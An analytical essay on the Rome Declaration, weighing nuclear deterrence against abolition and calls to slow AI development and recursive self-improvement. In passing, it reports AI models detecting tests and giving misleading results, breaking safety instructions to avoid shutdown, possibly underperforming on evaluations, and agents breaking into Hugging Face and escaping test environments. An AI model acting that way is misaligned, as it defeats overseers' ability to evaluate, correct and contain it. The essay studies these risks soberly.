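In a statement to the TPNW's first review conference in December, the doctors' group IPPNW (2026) argued from the medical rule that when a disease has no cure, the only option is prevention. Kati Juva, the Finnish neurologist who delivered the statement, said that the Hiroshima bomb destroyed 42 of the city's 45 hospitals and that the Nagasaki bomb killed some 900 doctors, nurses, professors, students and patients at the city's university hospital. She added that soot from a war involving a fraction of today's weapons would ruin harvests around the world, and that more than 95% of people in Finland would lack adequate food within two years.

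If a nuclear war would be this bad, even a small yearly chance of one is hard to accept, because the risk adds up for as long as the weapons exist. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told the same conference that eliminating nuclear weapons completely is "the only guarantee they will never be used again", according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026).

Melissa Parke, who directs ICAN and attended the Assembly, objects to deterrence however likely it is to work. In CBCEW's *Nuclear weapons and AI demand a new way of thinking*, she points out that "deterrence" has "terror" at its root and asks, "Is that the way we want to live?" The Catholic Church has condemned the possession of nuclear weapons since 2017, so evidence that deterrence works would not necessarily change its position either.

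None of these arguments depends on AI, which Juva's statement did not mention.

### Ruth Mitchell's argument from AI

Mitchell, who chairs IPPNW's board, argued in the group's press release on the Assembly that nuclear weapons must be abolished because the integration of AI into nuclear systems is well under way and nobody can reverse it. Her conclusion depends on two further premises that she did not state.

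1. **Armed forces are already building AI into nuclear systems.** This is probably true of the United States, whose Strategic Command calls AI "integral" to its mission. Other governments have disclosed too little for outsiders to judge.
2. **Nobody can reverse this.** As it stands, this is too strong, because a government can remove a program from a warning centre. But it could hardly prove to a rival that it had done so. The European Leadership Network commentary also notes that AI is already embedded in intelligence analysis and military planning, which nuclear forces rely on.
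3. **Safeguards cannot reduce the danger to an acceptable level.** Mitchell gives no argument for this. Independent sensors, longer decision times and a second person's consent would all reduce the risk, and she would have to show that what remained was still intolerable.
4. **Governments can eliminate the weapons without creating a worse danger.** Inspectors can count warheads more easily than they can check software, which favours her. But nobody can reverse the knowledge of how to build a bomb either.

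AI makes abolition more urgent for those who already think nuclear weapons are too dangerous to keep. Someone who trusts deterrence could accept Mitchell's first two premises and ask for better safeguards instead.

### Deterrence among three or more powers

David Gross sees no way for mutual assured destruction to have "any fixed point but disaster" with three nuclear powers, let alone nine, according to the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings press release. A fixed point is a situation that nobody has a reason to change. Two rivals can reach one if each could still retaliate after an attack, because neither would then gain by striking first.

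The simplest argument for his view is that two rivals can have equal forces, but three cannot each match the other two combined, as Hudson Institute's *How China's Nuclear Ambitions Will Change Deterrence* observes. If their arsenals are *a*, *b* and *c*, then *a* ≥ *b* + *c* and *b* ≥ *a* + *c* can both hold only if *c* is zero. If each country starts with 1,550 deployed warheads, the old New START limit, the United States needs 3,100 to match Russia and China together. Russia then needs 4,650 and China 7,750, which leaves the United States behind again.

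However, countries can deter each other without matching forces. The same article cites an American estimate from the Cold War that 400 weapons would be enough to retaliate against the Soviet Union. If the same number sufficed against China, the United States would need 800 warheads that could survive an attack to deter both. All three countries could meet this standard at once if none could destroy the others' submarines. *The U.S. Nuclear Arsenal Can Deter Both China and Russia* (Glaser, Acton and Fetter, 2023) argues that the American arsenal can deter two large rivals.

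Other American strategists want nuclear weapons for more than retaliation. NIPP (2025), a think tank that favours a strong nuclear force, recommends planning for two nuclear wars, with enough weapons to achieve US objectives against Russia and China "sequentially or simultaneously". If those objectives include destroying the other side's missiles, the United States needs more warheads whenever Russia or China builds more missiles, and the arms race has no obvious end. Gross's pessimism is therefore more justified if governments plan to fight a nuclear war than if they plan only to retaliate.

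Deterrence theorists disagree about the general case. Zagare, in *Tri-polar Deterrence*, considers one country defending the status quo against two challengers:

- If the challengers have separate disputes, a defender that can deter the harder one can also deter the other.
- If they act together, the situation is like the Cold War, and existing theory covers it.
- If one would join in only after the other had started a conflict, existing theory is not enough. China might, for example, move against Taiwan while the United States was fighting Russia.

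Cioffi-Revilla, who applies mathematics to international security, is closer to Gross. He argues that no level of armaments makes deterrence stable among three or more adversaries unless they form two alliances. But he thinks military and diplomatic measures together could reduce the instability. AFSTRAT A5's *Asymmetric Core*, a summary of US Air Force research, goes further and calls global stability "mathematically impossible" with three major nuclear powers and several regional ones. The research uses a branch of game theory in which an arrangement is unstable if some group of countries could do better by leaving it. Countries could keep changing partners for decades without firing a missile.

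China tested its first nuclear bomb in 1964, when it was hostile to both superpowers, and its 1969 border conflict with the Soviet Union did not lead to nuclear war. But its arsenal was tiny at the time, so this is only limited evidence about what would happen among three countries with large arsenals.

Even if Gross is right, it does not follow that nuclear weapons should be eliminated. A treaty limiting all three arsenals might also stabilise them. And after disarmament, at least nine countries would still know how to rebuild their weapons, so rivalry among several powers would continue.

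### The case for keeping a deterrent

The great powers have not fought a world war since 1945, and defenders of deterrence give nuclear weapons much of the credit. Lawrence Freedman, a British historian of strategy, explains the reasoning in *Is Nuclear Deterrence Ethical and Legal?* Leaders who know that aggression could bring terrible retaliation act cautiously, which gives diplomats time to settle the conflict. Freedman worries that making nuclear war seem limited or lawful would weaken this caution. He also thinks even a small risk of retaliation can deter, so a country does not have to make its response automatic. If he is right, a government could give up automated launch and still deter attacks.

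The long peace is real, but it is hard to say what caused it. Europe's great powers went almost 40 years without fighting each other, from 1815 to the Crimean War, before nuclear weapons existed, though the present peace has lasted about twice as long. *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade* (2014) presents a mathematical model in which nuclear weapons alone do not make alliances stable, so trade or something else has to explain the peace. The evidence supports roughly the limited conclusion of *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), that peace between nuclear-armed states "arguably relied in part" on mutual assured destruction.

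European strategists now base their arguments mainly on the war in Ukraine. Majcin (2025), in *From umbrella to arsenal*, credits NATO's nuclear posture with keeping Russia off the alliance's territory. He adds that Russian nuclear threats considerably delayed Western decisions to send Ukraine tanks, fighter jets and long-range weapons. Because he doubts American protection will last, he wants France and Britain to build more warheads and new land-based missiles. He puts their combined arsenals at roughly 600 warheads, although his own figures of 290 for France and 225 for Britain add up to 515. Russia has more than 4,000.

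Abolitionists can use the same war as evidence, because Russia's nuclear weapons helped shield it while it invaded a neighbour. Freedman agrees that President Vladimir Putin's threats have kept Western governments from intervening more directly. A defender of deterrence would answer that this is why NATO cannot disarm before Russia does. The Rome Declaration does not call for NATO to disarm first, since the participants want negotiations that would bind everyone.

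The security of allies is a harder problem for the declaration. Many countries without nuclear weapons rely on an American promise to defend them, which gives them less reason to build their own. Majcin thinks that if the United States withdrew, a country such as Poland or Sweden might seek a nuclear weapon despite its obligations under the NPT. In principle 6, the participants ask states to reduce the role of nuclear weapons in their security doctrines, but they do not explain what would protect these allies instead. If the reduction is handled badly, more countries could end up with nuclear weapons even if the total number of warheads falls.

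In Washington, China's nuclear build-up has strengthened the case for a larger American arsenal. The Atlantic Council's *Nuclear priorities for the Trump administration* (2026) warns that the United States will soon have to deter two adversaries with arsenals as large as its own. This exaggerates China's arsenal, unless "soon" means well after 2030, but it shows how far the American debate has moved from disarmament.

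### Would countries rearm?

Thomas Schelling, the game theorist who won the 2005 Nobel Prize in economics, warned in 2009 that countries in a disarmed world would keep plans to rebuild their weapons quickly. In a serious crisis, each would fear that a rival had already started. The first to finish even a few bombs would have a brief monopoly, and its rival would have a strong reason to attack the factories.

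A government could also cheat by hiding warheads before the deadline. If inspectors missed 1% of today's 12,187 warheads, about 120 would stay hidden, more than Israel's estimated arsenal. That many hidden warheads hardly matter while Russia and the United States have thousands each, but they could be decisive once everyone else has none. South Africa is an encouraging precedent because it dismantled its six weapons and international inspectors later confirmed this, but checking six weapons was much easier than checking decades of Russian and American production would be.

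The best reply to Schelling is that rebuilding would take weeks or months, while a president responding to a missile warning has minutes. In a disarmed world, a false alarm could start a race to rearm, but not an immediate nuclear war, and governments would have time to discover the mistake. They could lengthen that time by destroying the plutonium and enriched uranium from the warheads. Nobody can make rearmament impossible, so "irreversible" elimination can only mean making it slow and hard to hide.

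### The facts in dispute

Abolition would make nuclear war less likely only if the yearly chance of a major war in which somebody rebuilds nuclear weapons and uses them is smaller than the yearly chance of nuclear war if countries keep their weapons. Suppose the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year if countries keep their weapons, and a disarmed world would have a major war every 50 years on average, or a 2% chance each year. Abolition would then reduce the risk if fewer than half of those wars turned nuclear.

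Most of the factual disagreement is about these three numbers. Estimates of *n* range from about 0.2% to Gross's 2%. The long peace is the main evidence that *w* would be higher without nuclear weapons, but it has other possible explanations. Nobody has direct evidence for *r*, because the nuclear powers have never all disarmed.

The sides also need to know how many people each kind of war would kill. The Second World War killed some 70 million people before any nuclear deterrent existed, so a disarmed world could still be terrible. A war with a few hastily rebuilt bombs would probably kill far fewer people than one fought with today's arsenals, especially if Juva is right about famine. The scale of that famine depends heavily on how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere, which scientists dispute. Two new studies welcomed by IPPNW may improve these estimates, though neither can establish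 whether deterrence works. One, by a UN scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war, is the first comprehensive UN study of the subject in nearly four decades. The other is an updated assessment by the World Health Organization.

### Reducing the risk while talks are blocked

Nikita Gryazin takes a middle position in the European Leadership Network commentary. He says practical risk reduction, such as hotlines and lower alert levels, can lessen the danger immediately while disarmament talks are blocked, but is not an alternative to disarmament.

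Such measures could greatly reduce the long-term chance of nuclear war if the risk kept falling. With a constant 1% chance each year, nuclear war is almost certain eventually. If the chance started at 1% and fell by a twentieth every year, the chance of one ever happening would be only about 18%. This weakens the claim that elimination is the only way to avoid nuclear war, although governments would have to keep reducing the risk indefinitely, and at present they are increasing it.

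The Rome Declaration is mostly consistent in taking this middle position. The participants reject mutual destruction as a basis for lasting security, which leaves room to make deterrence safer for now. Longer decision times would prevent accidents whether states pursue abolition or keep relying on deterrence, though abolitionists may worry that safer arsenals would reduce the pressure to eliminate them.

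Removing "strategic stability" from the later text was a mistake, though, because stability matters more as arsenals shrink. An attacker with a 90% chance of destroying each enemy submarine would probably fail to destroy all of a fleet of ten, but would have an 81% chance of destroying both submarines in a fleet of two. When few weapons remain, a country might therefore be more tempted to strike first than it is today. Negotiated abolition needs a plan for keeping those last stages stable, and the participants did not provide one.

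### Disarmament talks at the end of 2026

No nuclear-armed states are publicly known to be negotiating reductions. After the NPT review conference failed in May, its president, Do Hung Viet, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime", according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*. He had proposed four versions of a final document, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*, but members disagreed about subjects including the Middle East and Iran's nuclear programme. They will next meet in July 2028 to prepare for the 2031 review, according to a United Nations transcript.

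The TPNW's members had more success at their first review conference, in New York from 30 November to 4 December. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that they adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus. According to *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026), the declaration rejects "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" and urges every other country to join the treaty. It also calls an immediate end to reliance on nuclear weapons "imperative", whereas the Rome participants want a negotiated, time-bound process.

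None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended. The 75 members agreed on a UN-managed programme to match communities harmed by nuclear tests with offers of help, but postponed a trust fund to pay for it over the longer term. According to the Associated Press, Parke argued that the conference had still influenced nuclear powers, citing Britain's new inquiry into the veterans of its tests and France's expanded compensation for victims. The timing makes some influence plausible, but both measures deal with past tests and do not reduce current arsenals.

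Supporters of disarmament criticised the treaty's results too. In *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), the Arms Control Association's statement to the conference, Libby Flatoff said the TPNW had not put enough pressure on nuclear-armed states and was "not an adequate response" by itself. She urged the treaty's members to press the United States, Russia and China to freeze the size of their forces as a first step towards negotiated cuts. She also asked the members to demand that the five recognised nuclear powers begin technical talks on the risks of AI in their nuclear systems and report regularly on their progress.

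## Why did the declaration call for slowing AI development?

The Rome Declaration does not explain why AI development should slow, but its preamble and first two principles imply an argument. It describes AI as a race among nuclear-armed states and a few companies, in which anyone who slows down alone falls behind. It also warns that developers could create systems they cannot halt. If both points are right, competitors can slow down safely only by doing so together, as principle 4 proposes.

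The preamble connects this race to nuclear war only loosely. A better argument is that a government expecting a rival's AI to find its submarines or break into its command systems may raise alert levels, or rush its own AI into service before testing it properly. A slower race would give that government more time to build defences, though it would not remove any AI that armed forces already use.

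The participants also think that the concentration of AI in a few countries and companies leaves "limited incentives for cooperation". They are right that AI is concentrated. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China 15%. But this concentration could make a slowdown easier to arrange, because two governments could regulate 90% of that computing power. Other countries would have more reason to complain, since they would have little say over the terms.

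### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement works as a cycle:

1. An AI model helps researchers write code, design experiments and choose which ideas to pursue.
2. With its help, a company builds a better model sooner than it otherwise would have.
3. The new model is also better at AI research, so it speeds up work on its successor even more.

A partial version of this cycle has already begun. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, reports that Anthropic produces 80% of its code with its own Claude Code and that an OpenAI model cut OpenAI's cost of running its models by 20%. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describing a spectrum that runs from such everyday uses to "full RSI", in which models build their own successors with no human intervention or understanding. The Rome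 participants probably limited their demand to the fully automated form because a ban on the whole spectrum would outlaw ordinary programming tools.

Full automation also matters because people limit the speed of the cycle. Suppose people alone would need a year of research to produce a new model, and AI takes over either 90% of the work or all of it.

| AI's speed compared with people | Time per model if AI does 90% | Time per model if AI does everything |
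|---|---|---|
| the same | 12 months | 12 months |
| 10 times faster | 2.3 months | 1.2 months |
| 100 times faster | 1.3 months | about 4 days |

As long as people do a tenth of the work, each model takes at least 1.2 months, however fast the AI becomes. Full automation removes that minimum. The example leaves out the time needed to run experiments and build data centres, which would slow both versions. Improvements may also get harder to find. Nobody knows how much these limits would matter.

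Human researchers slow AI development, but they also check the work. A researcher who examines each new model might notice that it has started cheating on its tests. In a fully automated cycle, a flawed model would train and test its own successor and could pass the flaw on. The participants tried to deal with this by requiring "the means to monitor, and if needed, to halt such systems", but a company could wrongly believe it had those means. The UN panel warns that leading models can increasingly detect when they are being tested and can produce misleading results. In laboratory experiments, some have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

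### The UN panel on AI

The panel, which the participants "support" in principle 4, is the first global scientific body on AI. The UN General Assembly established it in 2025. Its 40 members come from every region and include two from the United States, two from China and one from Russia. They do not represent their governments. The co-chairs are the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, who also spoke at the Vatican Assembly.

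The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, two weeks before the Assembly opened and in time for a UN dialogue on AI governance in Geneva. It found that developers lack reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems. There is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and evidence is accumulating that some have not. The panel also highlighted benefits of AI, such as earlier detection of breast cancer and faster drug design.

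These findings support the participants' worry about systems that nobody can halt. The panel may describe the risks of fast development, but it cannot recommend the slowdown the participants propose, because its mandate is to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive".

The panel describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they act, but may be too late by the time they have it. Karen Hallberg similarly argued at the Assembly for acting before there is proof of harm. The dilemma is a good reason to prepare early but a weaker reason to adopt any particular measure, because a government acting on thin evidence could choose the wrong one.

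The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI may struggle to keep up with AI's progress. Its next annual report will inform a second dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page. One study the panel cites found that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks would become roughly three to six times longer in the ten months between the reports. The panel plans to publish shorter briefs on urgent subjects in the meantime.

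### Should rules cover development or only use?

Three days before the signing, specialists at Pugwash's workshop in Rome discussed the same problem. Pugwash reports the view that governance should focus on "the weaponization and application of AI" rather than try to regulate all AI development. Private companies do much of the work on AI, so arms control methods do not transfer directly. There was no consensus behind this view, but it is awkward for the declaration's call to slow AI development because Pugwash helped to organise the Assembly.

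The workshop's approach seems better for the nuclear dangers. A warning centre could misuse a model that already exists, and slowing the development of new ones would not prevent this. The software that classifies sensor data may not be frontier AI. Rules on how armed forces use AI address these cases directly.

But some dangers arise before anyone uses a model. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July did so during a test, so a rule limited to weapons and applications might not have applied to them.

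Recursive self-improvement is an exception to the disagreement. Automating AI research is itself a use of AI, so the workshop's specialists could support a rule against fully automating it without contradicting their approach. Such a rule would not restrict medical or commercial uses. The general slowdown in principle 4 is much harder to reconcile with that approach.

### Is the AI race like the nuclear race?

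The Rome participants call the AI race "equally dangerous" to the nuclear one, and this is the weakest part of the comparison. People have seen what nuclear weapons do to a city, while the worst dangers of AI are still predictions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) concedes that the Hugging Face breach hurt nobody and did little economic damage. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be a disaster, but a far smaller one than a large nuclear war. He expects the possible damage to grow from there, so the comparison depends on forecasts that nobody can yet check.

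The comparison works better for competition, since each side in both races speeds up partly because it expects the other to. But calling AI development a race can itself do harm, because a government told that it is in a race may simply try to win. The Pugwash workshop listed this framing among the pressures that encourage companies and governments to deploy AI quickly.

Jones (2025), in *From nuclear stability to AI safety*, reports three objections to copying nuclear governance: states do not control AI, there are no reliable tools for verifying limits on it, and it is harder to contain. He still thinks that nuclear experts can help, because they understand how to build norms between competitors. All three objections are serious, but the one about containment applies less to computer chips, because a few countries control essential parts of the supply chain, much as a few once controlled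 the supply of enriched uranium. Once a company lets people download a finished model, however, nobody can get every copy back.

There is also no obvious AI equivalent of a stable nuclear balance. A country that can retaliate after any attack gains little from more warheads, so it can safely stop building them. In AI, a small lead could grow if the leader's models speed up its research, so competitors may never feel safe stopping. Some researchers have proposed "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which the threat of sabotage would deter any state from seeking dominance in AI. The Rome participants would be unlikely to accept this, because they reject fear as a basis for lasting security.

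Finally, restraint has a greater downside for AI than for nuclear weapons, because slower AI development could mean slower medical research. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A slowdown could still be justified, but its supporters have to show that the time gained would reduce the danger enough to justify the delay.

A nuclear reactor may be a better analogy. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of AI companies, Leo Gao of OpenAI compares AI that builds better AI to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction". In 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago could keep its chain reaction barely self-sustaining because they had measured how fast it would grow and could stop it with cadmium rods. The declaration's clause on monitoring and halting calls for similar safeguards, but AI researchers do not yet have measurements or controls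 as dependable as Fermi's.

### What AI companies did next

*Pacing the Frontier* appeared 12 days after the participants signed the Rome Declaration. Clarke dates *Pacing the Frontier* to 29 July, but SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported on 28 July that 1,134 people had signed it that day. It later reached 1,386 signatories, including Amodei, Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

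The employees who signed ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They want the option to slow down, not an immediate slowdown. This is close to the declaration's request to "enable" a slowdown, though the employees focus on automated AI research. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, added that the idea works only internationally and that a bad version could make things worse.

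There is no evidence that the declaration caused the statement. The employees do not mention it, and some of them already held similar views. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei had called in June for mandatory tests for risks including automated AI research. The Hugging Face breach is more likely to have influenced the timing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July and paused its own model training in response. The pause lasted two weeks, according to Kahn (2026).

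In September, Amodei said he wanted to slow down because of the breach and because progress had been much faster since the summer, which he attributed mainly to AI's growing role in building AI. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He thinks even one or two extra years could now greatly reduce the risk.

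On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that his company, Anthropic, had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (making the model behave as intended). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety projects. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable.

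The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because research continues during the delay. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, since a delay can seriously hurt one company's position while barely slowing the industry.

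The group expects more from waiting periods, if companies keep to them while AI increasingly takes over AI research. Its median estimates are very uncertain:

| Wait before using a new model for AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |

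Amodei recommends the longer wait as a legal requirement but considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) considers 14 days hopelessly short. Even over six generations of models, the waits would total only 12 weeks. He compares Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows down slightly when he needs to stop. The Rome participants did not say how long a slowdown should last, so all of these people could claim to agree with them.

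### What a coordinated slowdown would need

Competitors would first have to agree on what triggers a slowdown. One option is a capability threshold, beyond which a company may not train or release a model until it improves its safety measures. This targets the danger directly, but evaluators would have to judge what a model can do and whether the safeguards are good enough. Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Computing power would be easier to measure, but a cap would restrict harmless research too. A waiting period is simpler, but a company could avoid it by calling each new model a minor update.

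Any threshold also depends on good tests. The UN panel describes evaluation methods as underdeveloped and institutions for independent assessment as "embryonic". A model that detected a test and deliberately underperformed could score below the threshold even if its abilities exceeded it.

The companies would then need to know that their rivals were complying. Amodei proposes that each company give outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have, as banks sometimes do with government supervisors. Anthropic has committed to this on its own. The evaluators could check which models researchers were using during a waiting period, which satellite images of a data centre would not show. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that companies need "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

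The effect of verification depends on what the companies want. Proof that the others had slowed might be enough if each company would prefer a general slowdown to winning the race. If each would rather keep going while the others slow, the agreement would also need penalties. Company leaders' public support for pacing fits the first case, but it is weak evidence because they risk little by expressing it.

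China is a harder problem. Amodei says that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so American companies could lose their lead if they alone slowed down for longer than that. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take a slowdown of many years, which would probably require international coordination. He wants the United States to pause AI research first, partly to show China that it is serious. This would be a large risk for the US government, because China might use the pause to catch up.

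### The antitrust suit

A slowdown that companies arranged among themselves could also be illegal. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, even for a good purpose. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on behalf of subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies reduced the value of their subscriptions by agreeing to slow AI development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They date most of the coordination to 12 September, when Amodei published his first essay on pacing and OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with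 it. They also cite *Pacing the Frontier* as evidence that the coordination began earlier.

The July statement looks like weak evidence of an agreement, because its signatories asked the US government to act, and competitors are generally allowed to lobby the government together. The September exchange is a bigger problem for the companies, although four executives can publicly support the same idea without having made an agreement.

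The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also accept companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. OpenAI acted alone later that month, pausing training for a second time after its agents again escaped a test environment.

Amodei had foreseen the antitrust problem and asked the US government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least enable them. The Rome participants did not mention antitrust law when they asked corporations to help establish "shared mechanisms." Companies would probably face less legal risk if they developed safety tests together than if they agreed on how fast to train new models. Congress could largely avoid the problem by setting the same limit for every American company, but Chinese developers would follow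 a matching limit only if their own government imposed one.

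## Have such appeals changed policy?

Appeals by scientists and religious leaders have helped change nuclear policy a few times, usually when a government already had its own reasons to act. Alexandra Bell, who heads the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and helped organise the Chicago meeting, makes a stronger claim. In Truthout's *Scientists Say Public Engagement and Pressure Are Key to Reducing Nuclear Risks* (2025), she argues that every major reduction in nuclear threats followed years or decades of grassroots organising. The article's examples are the 1963 test ban and the American and Soviet cuts of the 1980s.

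Even if a movement came before each agreement, the movements may not have caused the agreements. Movements also came before long periods in which nothing improved. The world had fewer than 3,000 nuclear warheads in 1955, when Russell and the Mainau laureates issued their appeals, and about 70,300 in 1986. Governments might have built even more without the protests, but nobody can measure that. Individual decisions provide better evidence because historians can ask who the leader listened to and what other reasons the government had for making the same choice.

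### Linus Pauling and the test ban

In May 1957 Linus Pauling, an American chemist who had won the Nobel Prize three years earlier, drafted an appeal for an international agreement to stop nuclear tests. The following January he and his wife, Ava Helen Pauling, gave the UN secretary-general the names of more than 9,000 scientists who had signed it. Fallout from the tests contained strontium-90, which the body absorbs much as it absorbs calcium, and researchers in St Louis were soon measuring it in children's baby teeth. In November 1961 women in dozens of American cities marched for an end to testing.

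The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in August 1963 that banned all nuclear tests except those underground. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, later gave much of the credit to Pauling and two protest groups, SANE and Women Strike for Peace. Wiesner is a good witness because he saw the decision from inside the White House, though he had wanted a ban himself.

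Public pressure helps to explain why Western governments wanted a test ban, but not why they got one in the summer of 1963. The US government had proposed a ban on tests in the atmosphere in 1959 and again, with Britain, in 1962. The Soviet government refused until July 1963, and Soviet voters had no means of making it change its position. By then the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both sides, and the Soviet Union had quarrelled with China, whose bomb programme a test ban might hinder.

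The campaigner Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who had helped found SANE, carried messages between Kennedy, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and Pope John XXIII in 1962 and 1963. After seeing Khrushchev in April 1963, he urged Kennedy to make a fresh approach. Kennedy, who may have been planning something similar anyway, gave a conciliatory speech in June, and the final talks opened in Moscow in July.

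The treaty ended most fallout, but the arms race continued. The United States carried out about 700 more tests underground, and much of the public lost interest once the tests stopped contaminating milk.

### Pugwash and missile defence

At a Pugwash conference in India in early 1964, two American scientists argued that missile defences speed up the arms race, an argument the Chicago group repeated in 2025. Many Soviet officials found this perverse. As late as 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, publicly defended missile defence as a way of saving lives, but in 1972 his government signed a treaty that strictly limited it.

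The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, who studied Soviet documents and interviewed participants for *Unarmed Forces* (1999), gives such unofficial meetings part of the credit. The Soviet scientists who attended them often advised their government and could repeat the argument at home.

The rival explanation is ordinary bargaining. In 1969 the US Senate narrowly approved an American defence system, and Soviet leaders had reason to fear a race against better technology. That would explain why they wanted a limit, but the scientists may have led them to see a limit on *defences* as useful to both sides. The two explanations are compatible, and the evidence does not show how much each contributed.

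Pugwash's ideas could also reach national leaders without changing policy. At a Pugwash meeting in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists suggested using sealed automatic stations, or "black boxes", to detect underground tests. Khrushchev offered Kennedy a version of the idea in December, but the two governments still disagreed about how many inspections to allow, so underground testing continued.

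### The physicians and Gorbachev

Few campaigners have had better access than the founders of IPPNW. One of them, Yevgeny Chazov, was the Soviet leadership's cardiologist. Another, the American cardiologist Bernard Lown, wanted the superpowers to start by halting nuclear tests, which either could do without negotiating.

Mikhail Gorbachev halted Soviet tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of Hiroshima. Lown and Chazov met him in December, and in January he extended the halt. In his book *Perestroika* (1987), he wrote that no serious politician had the right to disregard the doctors' conclusions. A politician's praise for supporters of his policy is weak evidence that they inspired it, but the doctors did meet Gorbachev, and his actions matched their demand.

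The Reagan administration dismissed the moratorium as propaganda. Soviet leaders had proposed test bans before, and Gorbachev also wanted to spend less on weapons. But he kept the moratorium going for about 18 months while the United States carried out more than 20 tests, which suggests it was more than a publicity gesture.

The physicians had no comparable access to Reagan. The United States did not join the halt, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987. Congress imposed an American moratorium in 1992, after the Cold War had ended.

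### Landmines and the TPNW

Six organisations began the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. Jody Williams, who spoke at the Assembly, coordinated it. The campaign's only demand was a total ban on anti-personnel mines. In 1996 the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, backed the campaign by inviting governments to sign a treaty within about a year, bypassing a UN forum where any state could block agreement. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty.

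Members have since destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines, so the treaty changed what armies owned. But many members were giving up a cheap weapon of limited military value, and the United States, Russia and China never joined. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have recently left because they feel threatened by Russia. If a norm against landmines weakens that quickly under pressure, a norm against nuclear weapons would be even harder to sustain.

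ICAN, which grew out of IPPNW, followed much the same plan to obtain the TPNW. It concentrated on what the weapons do to people, worked with sympathetic governments such as Austria's, and used a negotiation in which nuclear-armed states had no veto. In 2017, 122 governments voted to adopt the text. The campaign produced a treaty within about ten years, but it has not reduced arsenals, since no member of the treaty had nuclear weapons to destroy. The Arms Control Association advises members to press for a freeze, both in their ordinary dealings with Washington, Moscow and Beijing and at the UN Security Council. This amounts to seeking access to the governments the treaty has so far bypassed.

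### Have religious appeals changed minds?

The American bishops' 1983 letter on nuclear weapons is a useful test because pollsters were already asking Catholics about military spending. The sociologist Andrew Greeley reported that the share of Catholics who thought the country spent too much on arms rose from about a third to just over half within a year, while Protestant opinion hardly changed. The White House had taken the letter seriously enough to lobby the bishops while they were drafting it.

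The government never adopted the bishops' tests for deterrence. Reagan won a majority of Catholic voters in 1984, which suggests that a religious appeal can change what believers tell pollsters without changing how they vote.

### When appeals seem to work

| Campaign | Access to leaders | Main demand | Public movement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban | Cousins, to both sides | stop testing | large | partial ban in 1963 |
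| Missile defence | scientists who advised both governments | limit defences | some American protests | treaty in 1972 |
| Soviet moratorium | close in Moscow, little in Washington | stop testing | large in the West | one-sided halt, 1985–87 |
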